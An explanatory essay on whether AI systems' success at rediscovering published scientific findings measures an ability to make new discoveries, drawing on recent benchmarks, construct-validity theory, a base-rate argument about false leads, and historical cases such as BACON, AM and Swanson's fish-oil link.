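# Whether rediscovering known scientific ideas measures the ability to make new discoveries

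## Why a rediscovery score may not measure discovery

A rediscovery test withholds a published scientific finding from an AI system and scores whether the system reaches it. *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) built such a test from 51 chemistry and materials papers, most of them from *Nature*, *Science* and the *Nature* subjournals, and all first put online in 2024. Chemistry PhD students split each paper into a background (the research question and a short survey of existing methods), the outside ideas that inspired the work, and the hypothesis. The system received the background and a library of up to 3,000 chemistry papers to search for inspiration, and had to propose the hypothesis. *MOOSE-Chem* reports that the system proposed hypotheses very similar to many of the published ones. The paper also suggests that language models may already hold associations between pieces of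 knowledge that no scientist has noticed.

The researchers who build and criticise rediscovery tests disagree about how strongly recovering known hypotheses supports claims of an ability to find answers that nobody has yet.

The reference finding is the published result against which testers score an answer. In *MOOSE-Chem*, it is the hypothesis of the 2024 paper. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write code and draft hypotheses. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it writes code or calls a tool, receives the output, and uses that to choose its next step. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data is supposed to end. *MOOSE-Chem* used a model with training data up to December 2023 so that papers from 2024 would be new to it. Contamination occurs when the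 reference finding, or clues to it, get into the training data or the working materials anyway. A model that answers correctly may then only be repeating what it was given.

Date cutoffs reduce contamination but do not eliminate it. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test that asks systems to re-form published claims from frozen data, claims only "protocol-level blindness", meaning that its procedure can establish that the source conclusions never entered the workspace, but not that the underlying model was never trained on related papers. The material given to the system can also reveal part of the answer. Yang and colleagues wrote stricter versions of their questions and surveys because an insightful question can hint at the direction of the answer, and because many hypotheses make fairly small changes to methods that the survey already describes.

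Suppose, though, that a tester closes every leak. It is still unclear what the score measures.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a tester needs evidence that distinguishes between rival interpretations whenever a score is taken to measure a quality that no single observation defines. In their example, scores on a test called X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation as a statement about sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over bad marks. However, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with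 an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability people say it measures. The favoured interpretation of a rediscovery score is that it reflects the ability to make discoveries. At least three other things could explain the score: memory of the literature, skill at guessing the intended answer from a well-posed question, and a real but narrower skill at combining ingredients that someone else has supplied.

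Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' correct answers came from the data or from memory. They gave agents 18 questions about single-cell data (measurements of gene activity, cell by cell), using versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the answer was intact, deleted or reversed. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% with no data at all. Zhang and Li then credited a correct answer only if the same agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was deleted and followed the evidence when it was reversed. On that measure the agents scored 41%. One agent, looking for the gene that identifies endothelial cells, noted that the gene was missing from the dataset but still gave it as the answer. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs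 that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that remembered biology had interfered with the agents' use of the data.

The sample was small, with only 18 questions from one area of biology, and the questions had a fixed answer key, so they were not full rediscovery tasks. But the results are direct evidence that a right answer can come from a method the tester did not intend, and that the score alone does not show which method was used.

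Three kinds of evidence for construct validity matter most here. The first is that the test items are a representative sample of the situations in which people care about the ability. The second is that scores agree with other measures of the same ability. The third is that scores predict the outcome of interest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models, and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that target something similar, and only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

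Rediscovery tests face a difficulty on each count. Prediction concerns success on questions whose answers are not yet known. Transfer means that better rediscovery goes with, or causes, better performance on those questions, and observing it takes time and money. For agreement, there is no established measure of discovery to compare with. Most of the argument has been about content. Bean and colleagues illustrate how a convenient sample misleads with the example of an exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so good marks on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Published findings are convenient in a similar way, because the research behind them is already known to have succeeded.

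### The parts of discovery

Discovery involves choosing a question, proposing explanations, choosing experiments that could distinguish between them, deciding which lines of work to abandon, and recognising a result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a similar list and reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that combines these tasks. A predictive model does not qualify under this definition, however good its predictions, because people generally give it the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

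Rediscovery tests also give the system a lot of help, because the tester always chooses the question and knows that it has an answer worth publishing. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that choosing a problem differs in kind from solving one. Their recurring example is the search for solid battery electrolytes. A program can optimise a candidate material for whatever property someone specifies, but a person has to judge whether conductivity, stability at the interfaces or ease of manufacture currently holds the field back.

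Proposing explanations is the part of research that rediscovery tests reliably leave to the system. They differ in how much of the experimental work they leave to it. A *MOOSE-Chem* run includes no experiments. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) supplies raw data for 40 tasks and hides the target paper, so its agents choose the analyses but not what to measure. Other tests let the agent design and run its own computational experiments. The tests involve abandoning ideas to a limited extent. For example, *MOOSE-Chem* generates many candidate hypotheses and by default carries only the 15 that a language model rates highest into the next round.

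In a rediscovery test, the tester judges the system's final answer by comparing it with the reference finding. An undated note, *Known-target discovery benchmarks show reachability, not discovery closure*, makes this its central criticism. Open research has no easy way to judge whether a new idea is valuable, and a rediscovery test avoids the problem by using a finding already known to be valuable. A good score therefore shows reachability, meaning that the system can get from the ingredients it was given to that insight. It does not show that the system could have chosen the ingredients itself or picked out the insight from among equally fluent alternatives.

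There is some evidence that a system good at one part of discovery will not necessarily be good at the rest. *EurekaBench* (2026) set agents 26 long tasks in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics. It separately scored how well the mechanisms they found predicted the data and how many of 306 expected scientific insights those mechanisms supported. The agents beat human scientists on predictive accuracy but fell well short of them on insight. If agents can outperform scientists at one of two such closely related skills and trail them at the other, it seems risky to infer a system's judgment about which questions to pursue from its success on questions that someone else chose.

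### The survivor argument

The most specific objection to rediscovery tests concerns the material they use. It runs as follows.

1. Every reference finding is a survivor. Researchers pursued an idea, it held up, a journal or conference published it, and the test's designers picked it knowing all of this. (Choosing test material with knowledge of what turned out to be right is hindsight selection.)
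2. A set of survivors contains no false leads, that is, no ideas that looked promising when someone proposed them and turned out to be wrong or worthless.
3. A score shows how a system behaves on the kinds of item in the test. Anything further is extrapolation.
4. Therefore a rediscovery score cannot show how a system treats ideas that fail.

The first premise has a long history outside AI. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes a version familiar to investors, in which a benchmark that draws its questions from companies trading today leaves out the bankrupt ones and makes trading strategies look better than they are. Dahl (2026) applies the point to research ideas, in reply to a comparison by Chen, Zhao and Cohan. They found that ideas from language models lean much more heavily than published papers towards "bridges" between neighbouring literatures.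 Dahl replies that published papers are not a random sample of the ideas researchers have. Researchers mention projects in lab meetings or try them for a week, then drop them because a colleague is sceptical or a funder is unimpressed. Bridging ideas may be just as common in human brainstorming but get dropped more often before publication. Dahl offers this as a possibility and does not estimate the size of the effect. To settle the question, he would give human researchers the same summaries of prior work that the models received and ask for their first ideas, before any development or review. He also suggests sampling the "idea graveyard" of rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals.

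Premise 2 needs a small correction, because published findings can be false. Zhang and Li found 22 benchmark questions that the supplied data could decide, and had to discard four of them because the data did not support the official answer. So a set of reference findings may well include a few false ones. Because the test counts these as correct, a system that rejected one would lose marks. This makes the objection slightly stronger.

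Some arithmetic shows how much the missing information matters. Let p be the base rate of a field, meaning the share of its candidate ideas that would prove right if someone pursued them. Let T be the chance that a system backs an idea that is in fact right, and F the chance that it backs one that is in fact wrong. Then, of the ideas the system backs, the share that are right is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

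Two systems can get the same score on a test made up only of ideas that proved right, yet differ greatly in how well they would guide a laboratory. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate ideas are right, a base rate of 5%, and both systems have T = 60%, so each backs 30 of the right ideas. The first has F = 5% and also backs about 48 of the 950 wrong ideas, so about 39% of the ideas it backs are right. The second has F = 50% and backs 475 wrong ideas, so about 6% of the ideas it backs are right. A laboratory that followed the second system would do barely better than one that chose ideas at random.

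These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on the base rate. If half of all candidate ideas are right, 92% of the first system's proposals are right and 55% of the second's, so the second is no longer useless. The problem is worst when right ideas are rare. With a 5% base rate and T at 60%, a system needs an F of about 3% or lower for at least half of its proposals to be right. At the same base rate, a system that backs every idea has a T of 100% and gets full marks on any set of survivors, but only 5% of its proposals are right.

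This argument treats reaching an idea and backing it as the same thing, although a system might produce the right hypothesis and then rank it twentieth. It also assumes that a rediscovery test estimates only T. That second assumption is roughly correct for a test that asks for a hypothesis and checks it against the reference, but it is less secure in two situations. First, some tests penalize wrong claims as well as missing ones, as *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does for agents that try to recover machine-learning findings. Second, an agent that runs experiments will usually form some wrong hypotheses. If it cannot drop them when the results come in, it will not reach the finding, so a good score already contains some information about how it handles failure.

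That second point seems to me the best reply to the survivor argument, but it answers only part of it. The wrong turns in such a test occur within a question that has a publishable answer, so an agent that keeps going is working in a direction known to produce results. In open research, the whole question may be a false lead, and the right decision may be to stop.

There is only indirect evidence on whether current systems have a high F. Bisht and colleagues argue that language models cannot learn when to give up on a hypothesis from the published record they train on, because it leaves out most failures. They cite work by Ríos-García and colleagues covering more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. They also cite a 2016 result by Raccuglia and colleagues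 that suggests learning from failures could help. In that study, a model that had learned from unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds than experienced chemists did.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a more direct check, in which models would see only what was known at the start of each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate its probability of success. These forecasts would then be compared with the actual outcomes. Since the sample would include failed trials, the check would provide evidence about F as well as T. The paper hypothesizes that models will be too optimistic about the failed trials, but the experiment has not yet been run.

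### The case for rediscovery tests

The first argument for rediscovery tests is that new claims take a lot of work to check, because someone has to do the science. Bisht and colleagues, who are critics, report that in materials research a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months and produce a result that itself needs interpreting. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for building their test from known findings. Without a known answer, they argue, evaluators rely on a language model's opinion of a generated paper or on a single leaderboard number, and neither is good evidence of whether the system reasoned its way to a true conclusion. With a known answer, anyone can check the score and repeat the test on a later system to compare the two.

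One argument for rediscovery tests is that the alternative, judging systems by the new discoveries they claim, is hard to check at present. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 24 runnable research systems by what an outside reviewer could inspect. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. An evaluator who replaces rediscovery tests with "real discoveries" would therefore be relying mostly on claims that nobody has checked. Ding and colleagues consider rediscovery a genuine signal that resists contamination, though a backward-looking one.

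Low scores are still informative under the survivor argument, because only high scores need the extra premise. If a system cannot reconstruct a known insight when given the right question and materials, it is premature to claim that it will find unknown ones, as the note on known-target benchmarks concedes. *ResearchClawBench* reports that the seven agents it tested in 2026 were still far from reliable rediscovery of the target papers.

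The extra premise, that past performance predicts future performance, has some merit because much of what it takes to recover a finding (reading a field correctly, setting up an experiment that could come out either way, noticing what the results show) is also needed to make one. Cronbach and Meehl's account also allows for starting with an imperfect criterion. Early users of the Binet intelligence scale valued it because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments of their pupils. Once other evidence about the scale had accumulated, psychologists would trust the scores over the teachers' judgments. A defender can treat rediscovery like those judgments, as a rough first criterion that better ones will replace, but the analogy holds only if someone goes on to collect the other evidence.

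In 2026 the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Wang and colleagues are the clearest advocates, and conclude that rediscovery lets people evaluate open-ended discovery rigorously. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, also lean towards rediscovery. They pair rediscovery tasks with open questions and read the results together as a sign of meaningful progress, but admit that their agents spend considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising. Among the sceptics, King takes rediscovery as evidence of competence but not of creativity, and ranks prospective tests highest, in which the system commits to an answer before anyone knows the right one. Bisht and colleagues doubt that most current science benchmarks measure what people want from an autonomous scientist. *TruthInsightBench* combines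 both positions, since it is a retrospective test but says that a high score should not be taken as evidence of a real first discovery.

The disagreement is mostly an empirical one about how T and F are related. If systems that are better at reaching right ideas are also better at rejecting wrong ones, which is plausible when both abilities come from understanding a field, then a rediscovery score will rank systems in roughly the right order, even though it doesn't measure how often any of them will be right. But T can also rise because a system proposes more ideas or accepts them more readily, and then F rises too. If the second system in the example raised its T from 60% to 90% and its F from 50% to 75%, its rediscovery score would go up by half, but the share of its backed ideas that are right would stay at 6%.

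## BACON and Kepler's third law

When a language model rediscovers a known result, the obvious explanation is that it remembered it. BACON, a program Pat Langley first described in 1977, had no memory of any literature, so it shows what other kinds of help a rediscovery test can give. Langley developed it through at least six versions with Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, and named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted science to derive general laws from observations. BACON takes a table of numbers and looks for a formula that fits all of them. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619. The law is that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to orbit the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

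### How the program finds a law

Three rules do most of the work, as Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe them:

- If a quantity is constant, report a law.
- If two quantities rise together, form their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, form their product.

BACON treats each new ratio or product like a measured quantity, so it can use that result in further combinations. The table below shows the rules applied to four planets, with distance D in units of the Earth's distance and period P in years.

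| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |

Orbital distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant to within about 0.2%. After these three steps, the program reports Kepler's third law.

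When the data contain errors, the program needs a rule for what counts as constant. Langley's first paper on the program, *BACON* (1977), acknowledges that the original version could not handle noise at all. *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025) describes a version rebuilt in a modern programming language, in which a quantity counts as constant if every value lies within a chosen fraction of the mean. With that fraction set at 40%, the program would stop at the first step above and wrongly report that D/P is constant.

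Later versions handle several variables by finding laws in layers. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Żytkow and colleagues, 1984) works through an example with a gas, in which BACON can set the pressure, the temperature in Celsius and the quantity of gas, and read off the volume. It holds temperature and quantity fixed, varies the pressure, and finds that pressure times volume is constant. At another temperature, the constant has a different value. BACON looks for a law among these constants and finds that they lie on a straight line when plotted against temperature. The slope and intercept of that line are proportional to the quantity of gas. Putting the layers together gives the ideal gas law, PV = 8.32N(T + 273), where P is now pressure. Nobody had given the program the Kelvin scale, but adding 273 to the Celsius temperature effectively converts it to kelvins.

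BACON can also assign new numbers to named things. For example, when the final temperature of a mixture depends on whether one of the liquids is water or mercury, the program assigns each substance a number that makes the formula work. The chemist Joseph Black called this number specific heat. BACON therefore creates new quantities rather than only rearranging the columns it receives, though it builds them all from measurements and labels that a person has chosen.

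### What people had already done

Choosing those measurements was much of Kepler's work. Nobody can measure a planet's distance from the Sun directly from the Earth. Astronomers had to accept that the planets go round the Sun before the column headed D made sense, and filling it in took years of observations and a lot of geometry. Kepler also had to suspect that distance and period were related by an exact formula. A program given a two-column table of D and P doesn't have to do any of this. Langley and colleagues conceded in 1984 that the programmer provides the relevant variables and that BACON has no account of how scientists decide which ones to use. BACON.3 could discover that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it, according to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, but a person still had to list the variables.

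The data also made the law easier to find. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher and historian of science Albrecht Heeffer compared the tables given to the program with the data available at the time of each discovery. BACON.1 found Kepler's law in a table of three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Its developers said openly that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly.

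Heeffer argues that these three points do not even single out Kepler's law, because the formula

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

fits them just as well. He concludes that BACON.1 preferred Kepler's version because its developers had set up the rules to find it. The complaint about three points is fair, since some formula of this type will pass through any three points with different distances. It is less damaging once real planets are in the table. For Mercury, Heeffer's formula gives a period slightly below zero. So the invented data made for a weak test, but a better test was easy to construct.

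BACON.3 used realistic distances for six planets, and Heeffer accepts that they match the ones Kepler had. Instead of the period, the program was given the angle between each planet and a fixed star, measured from the Sun at different times. It found that this angle grows steadily and used the rate of growth as its second variable. For the Earth this rate is 0.986 degrees a day, or 360 degrees divided by the number of days in a year. The program therefore did one more step of the work itself than if it had been given the period. But an astronomer on the Earth can calculate angles as seen from the Sun only after adopting a Sun-centred system. Heeffer found no table of such angles in the book where Kepler announced the law.

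The help is most obvious in another of BACON's successes, the law of refraction. When light passes from air into water it bends, and the ratio of the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction is constant. The developers gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles, and acknowledged in a note that they had simply told it to examine sines. In the table as Heeffer reproduces it, some of the sines for water and oil are above 1, which is impossible, so they cannot have come from measurements.

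Heeffer then asked what the program would have found in the historical data. For many centuries the main authority was a set of tables by Ptolemy, who lived in the second century. For light passing from air into water at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees, Ptolemy gave angles of refraction of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29 and 35 degrees. The steps between these angles are 7.5, 7, 6.5 and 6, shrinking by exactly half a degree each time, which doesn't happen in real refraction. Ancient astronomers commonly constructed tables this way, and someone had evidently smoothed the measurements to fit the pattern. A program that looked for the formula that best fitted Ptolemy's numbers would have found a quadratic equation and missed the law of refraction. Kepler noticed the regularity in a similar table and concluded that its author had tampered with the observations, but BACON had no way to suspect this.

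Bradshaw and colleagues mention that they debugged the early versions of BACON mainly on data for Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction, which is another reason to discount the result on Kepler's law. If developers adjust a program until it finds a particular law, its success with that law is weak evidence of how it would do on others. Black's law of mixtures is better evidence, because the developers had not built the program with it in mind. BACON.5 derived it correctly from the kind of data Black had, although BACON.4's earlier derivation had been incomplete.

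### What the program was meant to show

BACON's developers answered much of this by saying that they wanted to know whether ordinary problem-solving processes could produce a scientific discovery or whether discovery required some special creative faculty. They were not testing whether a machine could replace Kepler. Simon had argued since the late 1950s that creative thinking uses the same processes as everyday problem solving, applied for longer to vaguer problems. A running program can support that hypothesis by showing that a few simple rules are sufficient. Langley and colleagues accordingly say that their goal is to understand how scientists could have made such discoveries, not to explain the historical details. Bradshaw and colleagues also limit their claim to the path from data to laws, leaving out the collection of data and the invention of instruments.

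On this reading, BACON succeeded. King agrees in his history of the field, saying that the program was important because it broke one part of discovery into explicit operations, not because it rediscovered laws. Rediscovery is the natural test here, because a claim that these operations are enough to find Kepler's law has to be tested on Kepler's law.

But Bradshaw and colleagues define sufficiency in terms of the data the discoverer had and actually used. Invented planets and ready-made sines don't meet that condition. Some later claims were also more ambitious. Heeffer quotes the team's 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*, as saying that their processes, when executed, "actually make scientific discoveries". In the same book, they guess that finding laws in data might take 1% to 10% of a scientist's time. If that is even roughly right, a perfect score on BACON's tasks would cover at most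 a tenth of a scientist's work.

Whether Kepler himself worked this way is harder to settle. Bradshaw and colleagues call his third law "a product of pure Baconian induction", because no theory of his day dictated the form of the relation. Heeffer thinks Kepler worked in the opposite direction, starting with proportions from geometry and music and checking them against the observations, though he admits that nobody knows exactly how Kepler found the relation. By Kepler's own account, the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and he returned to it on 15 May. He had by then been working on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years, which is hard to explain on either account if the three steps in the table above were the difficult part.

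Bradshaw and colleagues came close to making this point. They considered telling BACON that the total quantity of heat stays the same when liquids are mixed. The program would then need almost no search, and the law would be so obvious that they found it hard to see why eighteenth-century scientists had struggled with it. Those scientists struggled because nobody had given them the right way to describe the problem.

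### The same table in front of people

An experiment that Simon helped run gives an idea of how much of the discovery is left to make once someone has the table. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets without telling them what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. Qin and Simon concluded from records of how the participants worked that they mostly searched through possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

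This supports BACON as a model of how people search for a formula, and the failure of most participants shows that the search is not trivial. But it also suggests that passing a rediscovery test doesn't show much about scientific ability. Four of the 14 participants found Kepler's third law, and presumably nobody would conclude that those four had Kepler's ability as a scientist. They could find a formula once someone else had assembled the right numbers. There is no obvious reason to conclude more about a program that passes the same test.

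The columns in the experiment had no labels, so a participant who had learned Kepler's law at school could not just recognise the question and write down the answer. Later tests of language models need this feature too.

### AM and the move to new territory

In 1976 Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It started from basic concepts rather than a table of data to explain, and used many heuristics (rules of thumb) to define new concepts, look for patterns among them and decide which were interesting. It arrived at natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and statements such as "every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way". AM chose which question to pursue next, so it did more of the research itself than BACON did.

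It was difficult to work out why AM succeeded. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as a case study of AI research built on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and described its techniques as "somewhat obscure". A reader who cannot tell which rules led AM to prime numbers cannot rule out that the programmer's knowledge of where the mathematics would lead had shaped those rules. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, granted that AM had shown interesting and novel behaviour but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures.

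AM is also one of the few early cases in which the same program went on from known ideas to less familiar ones. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute its limits to its apparent inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's rules were enough for mathematics that people already understood, but after that AM needed rules that nobody had written. Lenat tried to fix this with a successor, Eurisko, meant to discover heuristics too. A decade after AM appeared, Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's seeming promise "was not borne out". AM's rediscoveries were a poor guide to what it would do next, though one program is not much to generalise from.

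### Did the tradition produce anything new?

*Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell, 2010) describes a continual stream of programs that repeated historical discoveries and made new ones. This claim has some support. Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1970s, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. Some of its rules, for how a family of steroids breaks into fragments, were new enough to appear in the chemistry literature. In 1990 Żytkow and colleagues connected a discovery program to laboratory instruments, which King describes as the first time an AI system had controlled such equipment directly. Adam, a robot built by King's own group, proposed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast, chose experiments to distinguish between them and carried them out. King, who is not a neutral judge, calls it the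 first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

People still did much of the work. For Adam, they chose the organism and the type of question, and supplied the background biology as logical statements. Langley and colleagues had suggested a similar division of labour in 1984, in which BACON could serve as a scientist's assistant while the user designed its input and interpreted its output. Many of the published successes fit that description fairly well, since a person framed the problem, prepared the data and decided which of the program's results were worth a paper.

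None of this shows that skill at recovering old laws carries over to finding new ones. Showing that would require comparing programs that were good at recovering old laws with programs that were bad at it. The new results came largely from programs built for a specific scientific field, with a lot of expert knowledge in them. BACON, which made the famous rediscoveries, was a general-purpose program, and the laws its developers presented as its successes were already in the textbooks. Its ideas fed into its successors, so it was a useful piece of research, but that doesn't make its score a good predictor of new discoveries.

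The tables given to BACON also contained laws, so its successes are little evidence of how it would handle false leads. Heeffer gives a good example of a false lead, the Titius–Bode law. Eighteenth-century astronomers noticed that the distances of the planets follow the formula 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0 for Mercury and then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The formula fits the planets out to Mars to within about 5%, and the dwarf planet Ceres fills what had been a gap at k = 8. It works for Uranus too, but for Neptune it gives 38.8, when the true distance is about 30. BACON looks for straight-line relations as well as ratios and products, so given the values of k, it would probably have reported this formula as readily as Kepler's law. Newton later showed that Kepler's law follows, very nearly, from his theory of gravity. No comparable theory supports the Titius–Bode formula, but the table doesn't contain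 this information.

### Finding equations today

BACON's task is now called symbolic regression. Miller and Banerjee compared their rebuilt BACON with PySR, a widely used current program, on noisy data for the ideal gas law and Ohm's law. With only 27 data points, BACON was at least ten times closer to the true law. PySR did better on larger and more complicated problems.

Following Langley's practice, Miller and Banerjee counted BACON as able to find a law if at least one combination of settings led to it. PySR passed if the correct equation appeared anywhere in its list of candidates. Both criteria are reasonable for checking whether a program can find a known law, but someone with a new data set doesn't know the right law and so can't tell which settings or which candidate equation to believe. Miller and Banerjee's version of BACON also loosens its tolerance and tries again whenever it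 finds nothing, so that, they say, "a relationship will inevitably be found for every set". This helps with noisy data when there is a law to find, but the program will presumably report a law even when there isn't one.

When a language model proposes the equations, it may again succeed by remembering the law. A model that has read about the solar system could recognise 0.387 and 1.524 as the distances of Mercury and Mars from the Sun and write down Kepler's law without analysing the data. Removing the labels, as Qin and Simon did, therefore does not rule out recall.

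One remedy is to rewrite the equation so that the remembered form no longer fits. Suppose the table gives each planet's period P and its average speed v, with the Earth's speed set to 1. Speed is then D/P, and Kepler's law becomes v³P = 1, which almost nobody has memorised. BACON still finds the law in three steps. Speed falls as the period rises, so the program forms vP, then v²P, and then v³P, which is constant. If a language model finds the law from distances and periods but misses it from speeds and periods, recall probably contributed to its first answer. This evidence is not conclusive, because a rewritten equation can be harder to find for other reasons, such as being longer. Running a program with no remembered equations, like BACON, on both versions would show how much of the language model's drop in performance comes from the extra difficulty.

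Testing a model on an invented law that appears in no textbook would rule out recall more thoroughly. But even a model that passed would have been given a short list of variables by someone who knew that a formula connected them.

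## Fish oil, Raynaud's disease and discovery from the literature

BACON needed a person to choose its variables. In the 1980s Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed looking for discoveries among variables that thousands of researchers had already written about separately. Suppose one set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and none links A to C. A link between A and C is then a candidate discovery. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", because both halves are in print but the specialists who read one half don't read the other. His work started the field of literature-based discovery.

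Nobody knew whether his first example was right when he proposed it. A clinical trial tested it three years later, and developers of later programs used it to test whether their programs could rediscover it.

### From Raynaud's disease to fish oil

In Raynaud's disease, blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold and restrict the flow of blood. By 1986 there were about 2,000 articles on the disease and about 1,000 on fish oil in the diet, and the two groups of articles had almost nothing to do with each other. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes how Swanson connected them:

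1. He searched for articles on Raynaud's disease and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous (thick) and that their red blood cells were less able to change shape.
2. He then searched the literature on these properties of blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of those articles reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. He concluded that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

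He found a third connection in platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to form clots. They clumped more than usual in Raynaud's patients, and fish oil reduced the clumping.

The direction of each effect matters. If fish oil made blood thicker, the same words would link the same two sets of papers, but the sensible hypothesis would be that fish oil makes Raynaud's worse. King therefore argues that literature-based discovery should work with claims and evidence as well as words that appear together.

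Swanson found the fish oil link by reading titles himself. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, that lists the terms shared by the titles of two sets of papers. Bekhuis (2006) stresses in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that an expert still has to review this list and that only independent experiments can confirm the resulting hypotheses.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) carried out such an experiment with fish oil in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them knew who was taking which. After 12 weeks, all the patients took olive oil until week 17. The researchers measured blood pressure and flow in the patients' fingers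 in room air and in water baths as cold as 10°C, and timed how long it took for an attack to stop the blood flow.

In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer induce an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil.

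This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The rise from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes compares the fish oil group with itself, not with the placebo group. The trial's abstract gives p = 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9, where p is the chance of a difference at least that large if fish oil had no effect. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. The trial also tested Swanson's conclusion more than his reasoning. The rationale in its abstract is the effect of omega-3 fatty acids on blood vessels when the blood supply is poor, and the abstract reports no measurement of viscosity.

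The link received little clinical follow-up. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports a search for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's that found only five. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own. The fourth was the 1989 trial, and the fifth reported that fish oil had no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinemia, a syndrome in which Raynaud's is one of many symptoms.

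### Swanson's findings as a test

The usual test gives a program only the literature from before a discovery, along with one of the two terms it connects, and checks how high the program ranks the other. For example, a program might receive papers published before 1986 and the query "Raynaud's disease", and pass if it ranks fish oil near the top. Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay published the first independent test of this kind in 1996, and confirmed the fish oil link with statistics on the words in abstracts. Several other groups then tested their own programs on Swanson's findings. Bekhuis says this became common because clinical researchers had independently validated much of Swanson's work, and because the field had no other agreed criterion apart from expert opinion. In 2023, *Literature-based discovery*, a paper on the field's evaluation methods, still described replication as the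 most common method.

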